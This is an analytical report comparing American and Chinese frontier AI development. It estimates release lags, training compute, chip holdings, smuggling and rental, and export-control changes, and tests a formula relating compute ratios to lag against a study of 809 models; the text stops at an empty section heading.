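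Moonshot did some safety work before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. Like Anthropic, Moonshot therefore had a version that was better at hacking than the one it published, though Maier gives no dates for this work.

The delay for Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably short, because Moonshot announced it 99 days after Kimi K3, the model it builds on. Moonshot had to do the extra reinforcement learning and the safety work in that time, unless it started before announcing Kimi K3. However, one model is weak evidence about delays at Alibaba or ByteDance.

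### The size of the bias

Release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models, partly because leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The analyst scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at American companies could add about a month to the true lag.

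A month is a reasonable rough estimate of how much release dates understate the American lead in mid-2026. The corrections to Kimi K3's lag range from nine days on the ECI to almost two months on the Progress Index, before subtracting any delay at Moonshot. The error can approach four months when the comparison depends on a model that a company announced long before releasing it, as OpenAI did with o3. If Chinese companies hold their models for as long as American ones do, there is no bias, but the little evidence available suggests that their delays are shorter.

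Companies could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing, for each frontier model, the date they finished the version they tested and its scores on common benchmarks. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview does this only partly, because the February date is for an early version and most of the scores are for the final one. Companies would also need to publish this information for models they never release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. They could wait until a model is no longer commercially sensitive, since measuring a past lag doesn't require same-day disclosure. Chinese developers would have to publish the same dates, because correcting only the American ones would make China look further behind than it is.

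## How much computing power each side has and uses

Compute is the easiest to quantify of the three proposed explanations for the American lead. But one analyst can correctly estimate that the United States has five times as much as China and another that it has 13 times as much, because they count different chips. The ratio for single training runs can differ again, because laboratories use more of their compute for experiments and serving users combined than for final training runs.

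Analysts usually measure holdings of AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's total computing power has grown much faster than the amount it uses to train a flagship model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million, about 17 times as many, at the end of 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took only about three times as many operations to train as GPT-4, released in March 2023. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to run models for roughly a billion users and the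 other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Estimating one training run

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good example because DeepSeek published the inputs to the standard formula. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

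Multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and by six, as before, gives the pretraining compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁴. Using all 671 billion parameters would have made the answer 18 times too large.

We can check the result against the chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the chips could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula gives about a sixth of that. A large shortfall is normal, because chips spend time waiting for data and do part of the work at higher precision, which is slower. When a company discloses its chips but not how many tokens it trained on, analysts have to calculate the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed and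 guess what fraction they actually did.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only pretraining, and its most important omission is reinforcement learning. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to generate a token and about six more to learn from it. If DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train V3 on one trillion tokens that the model generated, this would have added 8 × 37 billion × 1 trillion operations, which is about 3 × 10²³, or 9% of the pretraining total.

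That example is invented, but the real additions are similar or larger. Epoch AI's estimate for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, is 18% higher than its estimate for V3. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the addition was about 40%. If developers keep expanding reinforcement learning, pretraining figures will understate the total by more and more.

The formula also omits the computing power used in failed runs. If training breaks down halfway and the developer starts again, only the successful run counts. The formula leaves out the computing power used to train small trial models and to generate training text with other models, too.

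The $5.6 million price quoted for DeepSeek-V3 is an estimate of the cost of renting chips for its training run. DeepSeek multiplied the run's 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users. The run used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s while the sales were legal, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, so V3 needed fewer than 2% of them.

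### American and Chinese training runs compared

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates and its confidence in each one.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
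| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GLM-4.6 | China | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

The Chinese figures are generally more reliable, because open weights reveal a model's size and technical reports often give the number of training tokens. The exception is Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba kept closed. Epoch lists the training compute of the American models o3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as unknown, and these include some of the strongest models of 2025.

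Training GPT-5 took about four times as many operations as training Qwen3-Max and about 16 times as many as training R1 or Kimi K2 Thinking. If the speculative figure for Qwen3-Max is right, the largest Chinese training run in the table was smaller than OpenAI's run for GPT-4, completed more than two years earlier.

These estimates date from the end of 2025, before DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and the American models of 2026. A total parameter count, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion, isn't enough to update the table, because the formula needs the number of parameters active for each token and the number of training tokens.

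### How analysts count chips

Epoch AI estimates each country's chip holdings from sales. It uses the revenue that Nvidia and other sellers report to calculate how many chips they delivered, then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The count includes chips that are not yet in use, because sellers often deliver to companies that assemble servers, and it may be months before the chips are running.

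By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, while Google alone had about 25%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Customs records track chips by country rather than by owner. The shares given earlier come from Epoch AI's import data, published in October 2026: 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

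Electrical capacity is the best guide to how much computing power some laboratories use. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how Epoch estimates the number of chips from electrical capacity, using the mix of chip models Nvidia sold each year and each model's power draw. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which is why OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year while its electrical capacity tripled.

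| American laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's roughly 20 million. The rest served other customers and purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show, so a country's total computing power is a poor measure of how much its best laboratory can use.

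Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese laboratories, so it does not allow a direct comparison between, for example, OpenAI and DeepSeek. But OpenAI alone was using more computing power than all Chinese companies together legally owned at that time, a little over a million H100-equivalents.

### Horinger, one of China's largest sites

Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on what companies disclose. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a data center's roof indicates how much power the building can use. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

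The campus has three zones with almost identical three-story buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it probably contains no powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four suitable buildings between them. Cottier and Bye estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that these four could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. Water vapor appeared above one building, and colored "ghosts" in the images showed that cooling fans were turning at others. Three of the four were operating by August 2026, and Epoch expected the fourth to start in December.

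Finally, Cottier and Bye worked out which chips were inside. They assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them, and matched each building's opening date to what Huawei was selling at the time. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

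Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Because Horinger's figure is uncertain, the share could be between 3% and 12%. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites could match or slightly exceed Horinger, but using either one instead would not change the comparison much.

In August 2024, the largest data center in the world, a Google site, had 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Horinger campus reached that size two years later. The size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

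Horinger also needs more electricity for the same work. Its three active buildings use 170 megawatts for computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 kilowatts for OpenAI, based on its disclosed power. The extra electricity use raises costs, but China has plenty of energy, so it is less of a limit than the supply of chips.

A site of this size still has a lot of computing power compared with what a single training run needs. If Huawei's chips achieved the same sixth of their peak speed that DeepSeek got from its H800s, Horinger could repeat V3's pretraining in about a day and a half, and in about a month it could perform as many operations as GPT-5 took. That assumption is optimistic, because the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.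 Even so, the estimate suggests that the chip shortage affects experiments, users and the very largest runs more than it affects runs of the size in the table.

### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies get compute in several ways, and official sales figures include only some of them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated how much compute each one provides, measured in H100-equivalents.

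| Source | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented overseas | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, also came to about 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

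Chips bought before the first American controls in October 2022 make up only about 63,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally. Nearly all the rest are versions that Nvidia designed to stay within the rules. The A800 and H800 were almost as good as the originals for arithmetic but had slower connections between chips. The later H20 had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, and counting them as 224,000 H100-equivalents probably understates how useful they are for serving users.

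Smuggling estimates vary widely because nobody knows how much goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China's gray market and how much each sells.

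Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling may also explain most of the difference between the two Chinese shares given above. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones gives about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world stock, which is close to the 10% from customs records.

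Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, when most were the better 910C. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Nvidia's AI chips could provide about 100 times as much total computing power as Huawei's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei that year and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined ratio of 99.

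Overseas rental is the largest source of computing power in ChinaTalk's table and the hardest to measure. Chinese companies use data centers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere that contain Nvidia's newest chips. The biggest unknown is how much computing power ByteDance uses at a cluster Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in long-distance communication. A reader of the article reasonably objected that the delay shouldn't prevent training. During a run, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside one site, not with engineers in China. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

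### How American export rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes most of the rules on chip exports. They have not become steadily stricter.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts chips above set limits on arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, including the A100 |
| October 2023 | New limits cover the A800 and H800 |
| November 17, 2023 | Exports to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries require a license |
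| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | H20 exports to China require a license |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restrictions, and China later restricts imports of the chip itself |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS starts to review H200 exports to China case by case |
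| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirms that the November 2023 rule on subsidiaries still applies |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule restricts remote access |

In January 2026, BIS loosened its licensing policy for chips as powerful as the H200. It had previously presumed that it would deny licenses for them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The new policy's conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, tests by an outside laboratory before each shipment, and a list of the buyer's remote users in China and seven other places.

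Large-scale exports could quickly change China's position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered a hypothetical export of three million H200s from the United States to China in 2026, and concluded that the chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. They would also roughly double ChinaTalk's total, since the H200 has about the same arithmetic power as the H100.

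Until November 2026, the rules treated buying and renting advanced chips differently. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to receive the chips, but the same company could generally rent identical ones from a local or American owner. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the license requirement as an ambiguity that BIS had to clear up.

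The November rule is meant to keep remote computing in third countries from being a way around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 used well over twice as many chips. Linked data centers count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

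The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centers that already provide significant compute to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

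If the rule ended all overseas rental, China would lose more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The actual loss depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how well it can identify remote customers. The rule would not have affected the Chinese models released by early December.

### The ratio and how it has changed

The American advantage in holdings is between about five and 13 times, depending on what counts as Chinese.

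| What the comparison includes | American compute | Chinese compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, without smuggling or rental | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 13 |
| Chips in each country | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Chips China can use, with smuggling and overseas rental | About 14.4 million | 2.8 million | About 5 |

The 14.4 million H100-equivalents are 72% of the world stock of 20 million. ChinaTalk's wide range for China would put the last ratio between three and eight. That ratio is the most relevant to what Chinese developers could do in 2026, because a rented chip can train a model as well as an owned one. The sevenfold ratio is a better guide to what they would have left if they lost access to overseas data centers.

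Among single training runs in 2025, GPT-5's used about four to 16 times as much computing power as those of the Chinese models in the table above. The largest American run would have used more than 30 times as much as the largest Chinese one, based on Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which is far above its figure for GPT-5.

The gap in chip ownership has widened. The five American companies' share of the world total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, while China's share fell. Smuggling and rental offset part of the widening, because both became important mainly after the October 2023 controls.

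A rough comparison suggests that China's computing power has fallen relative to OpenAI's since 2023, even counting smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and overseas rental. By October 2023 China had legally bought about 218,000 H100-equivalents, twice what OpenAI had at the end of that year. Two years later, China had about 1.8 million including smuggled and Chinese-made chips, roughly the same as OpenAI. Adding overseas rental brings China's total to about 1.6 times OpenAI's, still below the earlier ratio. But OpenAI's computing power grew faster than most of the industry's, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power probably rose less than this comparison implies.

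There is no comparable evidence for training runs. Training GPT-4 took about six times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 took about four times as many as Qwen3-Max, which suggests that the gap in training compute narrowed. But GPT-5 took 16 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking, which suggests that the gap widened. It may have done either since 2023.

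## The case that the lead rests on compute

If the American lead comes from compute and not from better methods, the Chinese lag should stay constant while the ratio of American to Chinese compute does, and grow when that ratio rises. The lag should also be longest on the tasks where scale matters most.

### A formula for the lag

The predicted lag depends on three quantities. R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. E is the follower's algorithmic efficiency divided by the leader's, so it is 1 if their methods are equally good and higher if the follower's are better. g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year.

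Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so the leader has R ÷ E times as much of it as the follower. A number of years ago, τ (tau), the leader had less than it has today, by a factor of e^(gτ). The lag is the value of τ at which the leader's past effective compute equals the follower's present effective compute:

e^(gτ) = R ÷ E

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

τ = (ln R − ln E) / g

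Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency sixfold. Its effective compute then grows 30-fold a year, so g is ln 30, or about 3.4. If both sides have equally good methods, ln E is zero, and a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lag of 2.3 / 3.4 years, or about eight months. A hundredfold advantage gives a lag of about 16 months, only twice as long, because the leader's effective compute takes the same time to grow by each factor of ten.

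We can also calculate E from a measured lag. In seven months, the leader's effective compute grows about 7.3-fold. If R is 10, a follower seven months behind must get about 1.4 times as much out of each operation as the leader. If R is 100, it must get about 14 times as much, which would mean its methods were far better.

A single new method usually changes E only a little. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* reports that Moonshot's Attention Residuals, a different way of connecting a network's layers, matched the standard design with 20% less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. If Moonshot had this method and American developers did not, its lag would shrink by about 24 days. Moonshot would need about ten such methods to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

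The predicted lag is also sensitive to g. The table gives the lag in months when both sides have equally good methods.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8.4 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 30-fold | 5.7 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| 100-fold | 4.2 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

Faster growth shortens the lag because the leader needed less time to build up its advantage.

### Putting in current estimates

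OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or 4.1-fold a year. With the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, its effective compute grew about 25-fold a year. Its flagship training runs grew much more slowly. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and took about three times as many operations to train. That is 1.6-fold growth a year, or about tenfold a year with the efficiency gain.

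The next table compares the predictions with a lag of six months, a reasonable estimate for the middle of 2026.

| Compute compared | R | Yearly growth | Predicted lag if E = 1 | E needed for a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips each country can use, with smuggling and rental | 5 | 25-fold | 6.0 months | 1.0 |
| Chips each country's companies own | 13 | 25-fold | 9.6 months | 2.6 |
| Training runs of GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 10-fold | 7.7 months | 1.4 |
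| Training runs of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 10-fold | 14.4 months | 5.1 |

The first row fits the compute explanation exactly, without any difference in methods. Given ChinaTalk's uncertainty about Chinese holdings, the predicted lag could be anywhere from four to eight months, which still fits. But the last row implies that Moonshot was five times as efficient as OpenAI. The formula itself calls for training compute, which supports using the last two rows, while the argument that research depends on total capacity supports using the first two. Different choices of inputs can produce almost any answer between six and 14 months, so the match in the first row is weak evidence.

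The growth rate may also have changed in 2026. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a pretrained network predicts text, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This is one company's result on code from its own codebase. It also excludes reinforcement learning, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

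If growth has sped up, a steady lag in months means that the American advantage is getting larger. At 25-fold growth a year, a six-month lag means a fivefold difference in effective compute. If g doubled, the same lag would mean a 25-fold difference. Chinese developers would have to speed up too just to stay six months behind, and even then R ÷ E would have risen from five to 25.

That larger advantage need not come from chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it.

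### Do the predictions fit the record?

China's lag on the ECI fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about four months in July 2025, while the American share of the world's AI chips was rising. This seems at first to count against the compute explanation.

Faster progress could explain much of the fall in the lag from 14 months to four. According to Epoch AI, ECI scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. If g doubled while R and E stayed the same, a 14-month lag would shrink to seven months. Timing could explain part of the rest, because the 14-month lag was measured just before a Chinese model caught up and the four-month lag on the day of a Chinese release.

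The prediction that a wider compute ratio lengthens the lag is hard to test because the effect is so small. At 25-fold growth, doubling the ratio adds only 2.6 months. The five largest American owners increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% to 71% in about two years. Even if China's share fell by a third over the same period, the lag should have grown by only about two months, and the measurements can easily be wrong by that much.

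Chinese models trail by more on tests of long, unfamiliar work, such as CAISI's private programming test and AISI's long cyber exercises. We would expect this if larger models handle such work better. But the same pattern would appear without any shortage of chips if developers trained their models for popular public tests.

Kimi K3 is better evidence that scale matters. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and was the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Lambert's *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* credits its success to scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, came from a quick switch to reasoning models. Kimi K3 was still 5.3 months behind on the ECI, about the same as Moonshot's previous model.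 The compute explanation can account for this if American developers scaled up just as fast.

### A study of 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by the MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), is the most systematic attempt to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. They collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. For each model, they calculated training compute with the usual formula and recorded the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, adjusted for random guessing.

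They then fitted this equation to the data, where y is a model's score:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period effect, which uses three periods of roughly equal length, captures methods that became available to everyone. The developer effect captures whatever makes all of one company's models better or worse than expected from their compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

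The fitted β was 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or 2.2. A model that answers half the questions correctly would answer 69% correctly with ten times the compute.

Dividing any of the other effects by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The period effect for the latest models was 0.692:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in late 2022 or 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024 or early 2025. Differences between developers were larger, with Microsoft and Nvidia getting about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. Models from the same company also varied in compute efficiency, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

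The growth in compute was far larger than any of these effects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, used about 5,000 times as much training compute and scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they summarize compute's share at the frontier as 80% to 90%.

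The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The remaining effect was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than OpenAI's models usually do.

Methods mattered more for small models. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers, and about 8,000-fold when the study included small ones. The study found similar results on a set of difficult mathematics problems, where compute accounted for about three quarters of frontier performance and shared methods gave an 11-fold gain.

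Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. However, their frontier result concerns why models improved over time, not why one country is ahead. If two developers both increased their compute 5,000-fold and one was always six months ahead because of better methods, compute would explain nearly all of their progress but none of the six-month gap between them.

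A comparison across all the models is more relevant to who is ahead. Compute explained 32% of the differences in scores, the developer explained 14%, and almost half remained unexplained. Among the major developers alone, compute explained 45%.

### How reliable are the study's figures?

The study's data on closed models are a serious weakness, because the developers do not publish parameter or token counts. The study uses estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's 2025 data. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution from compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, still most of the 2.5.

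Mertens and colleagues checked their results by leaving out the guessed compute figures, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period. But their figure for V3, 10^25.8 operations, is about 18 times too high, apparently because it counts all parameters instead of only the active ones. With the correct figure, V3 took about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the study's value of β, this difference explains only 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to V3. Better methods, or something else specific to V3, must explain the rest.

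The same mistake probably distorts the developer effects. The table converts the study's published coefficients for six developers into compute.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | Yes |
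| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | No |

The study estimates that OpenAI was more than four times as efficient as DeepSeek, but the 95% interval for OpenAI runs from about 0.2 to 550 times. The study therefore gives almost no information about the efficiency of the leading American laboratories.

Distillation may account for some of the largest effects, and the study lists "teacher models" among the possible sources of a developer's advantage. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written. The 50-fold reduction ends with Minitron 4B, a small model that Nvidia made by cutting down a larger one and training the result to imitate it. The study counts about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations for Minitron, enough to train it on only about 100 billion tokens, and leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

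The 809 models in the sample are also less varied than they appear, because most are modified versions of 211 base models, and the study assigns each version the compute of its base model. The effect of compute was weaker among larger models. For the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, β was only 0.467. At that value, compute still explains about 70% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

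Finally, the study leaves out reasoning models and the compute used for reinforcement learning, both of which have become much more important since March 2025. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress depends less on scale when they include the ten excluded reasoning models, though compute remains the largest factor.

More recent evidence suggests this omission matters a lot. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained networks predict text equally well. Among these models, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the recent progress in these models therefore came from outside pretraining. Better methods explain some of that progress, but reinforcement learning and long reasoning also take compute, so the result does not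 favor either explanation.

The study supports the claim that scale drove most of the progress up to early 2025, but it is weak evidence that compute explains the lead over China.

### What developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained for years about a shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research on its next generation of models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs just to serve customers. The same shortage caused the halt to new Kimi subscriptions that Krywko reported in July.

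Moonshot's plans indicate more specifically how much chips matter. The company rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access completely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not arrive until mid-2027.

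The lag formula predicts a smaller effect for China as a whole. Losing all overseas rental would cut ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute by more than a third, raising R from about five to eight. At 25-fold growth, this would cause a one-time increase in the lag of a little under two months. If Moonshot took twice as long to make each improvement of the same size, it would fall another six months behind every year. Moonshot may be more exposed to the loss of rental than other Chinese companies, or it may expect its less frequent releases to be larger improvements. The report on Moonshot relies on unnamed people describing an internal expectation, so it is not strong evidence for either figure.

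Z.ai's difficulties began before the new chip rule. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes the American government and AI companies clamping down at the same time. If the lag grows in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the limits on chips or the limits on distillation caused it.

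On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing network with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, better methods can make up for at least some of the difference in size.

American companies want more compute as well. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind attributed an unusually high score by its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to more compute and partly to organizational investment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that having enough compute to stay at the frontier was non-negotiable and that the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to provide it, according to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* ("Latest interview with Google's CEO"). But he also thought that some scarcity was good for researchers, because it pushed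 them to find more efficient algorithms.

A month after the Argon results, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI systems that help design, train and debug their successors were another major factor in the laboratory's progress (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since running those systems also takes compute.

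### Grok 3 and Ergo

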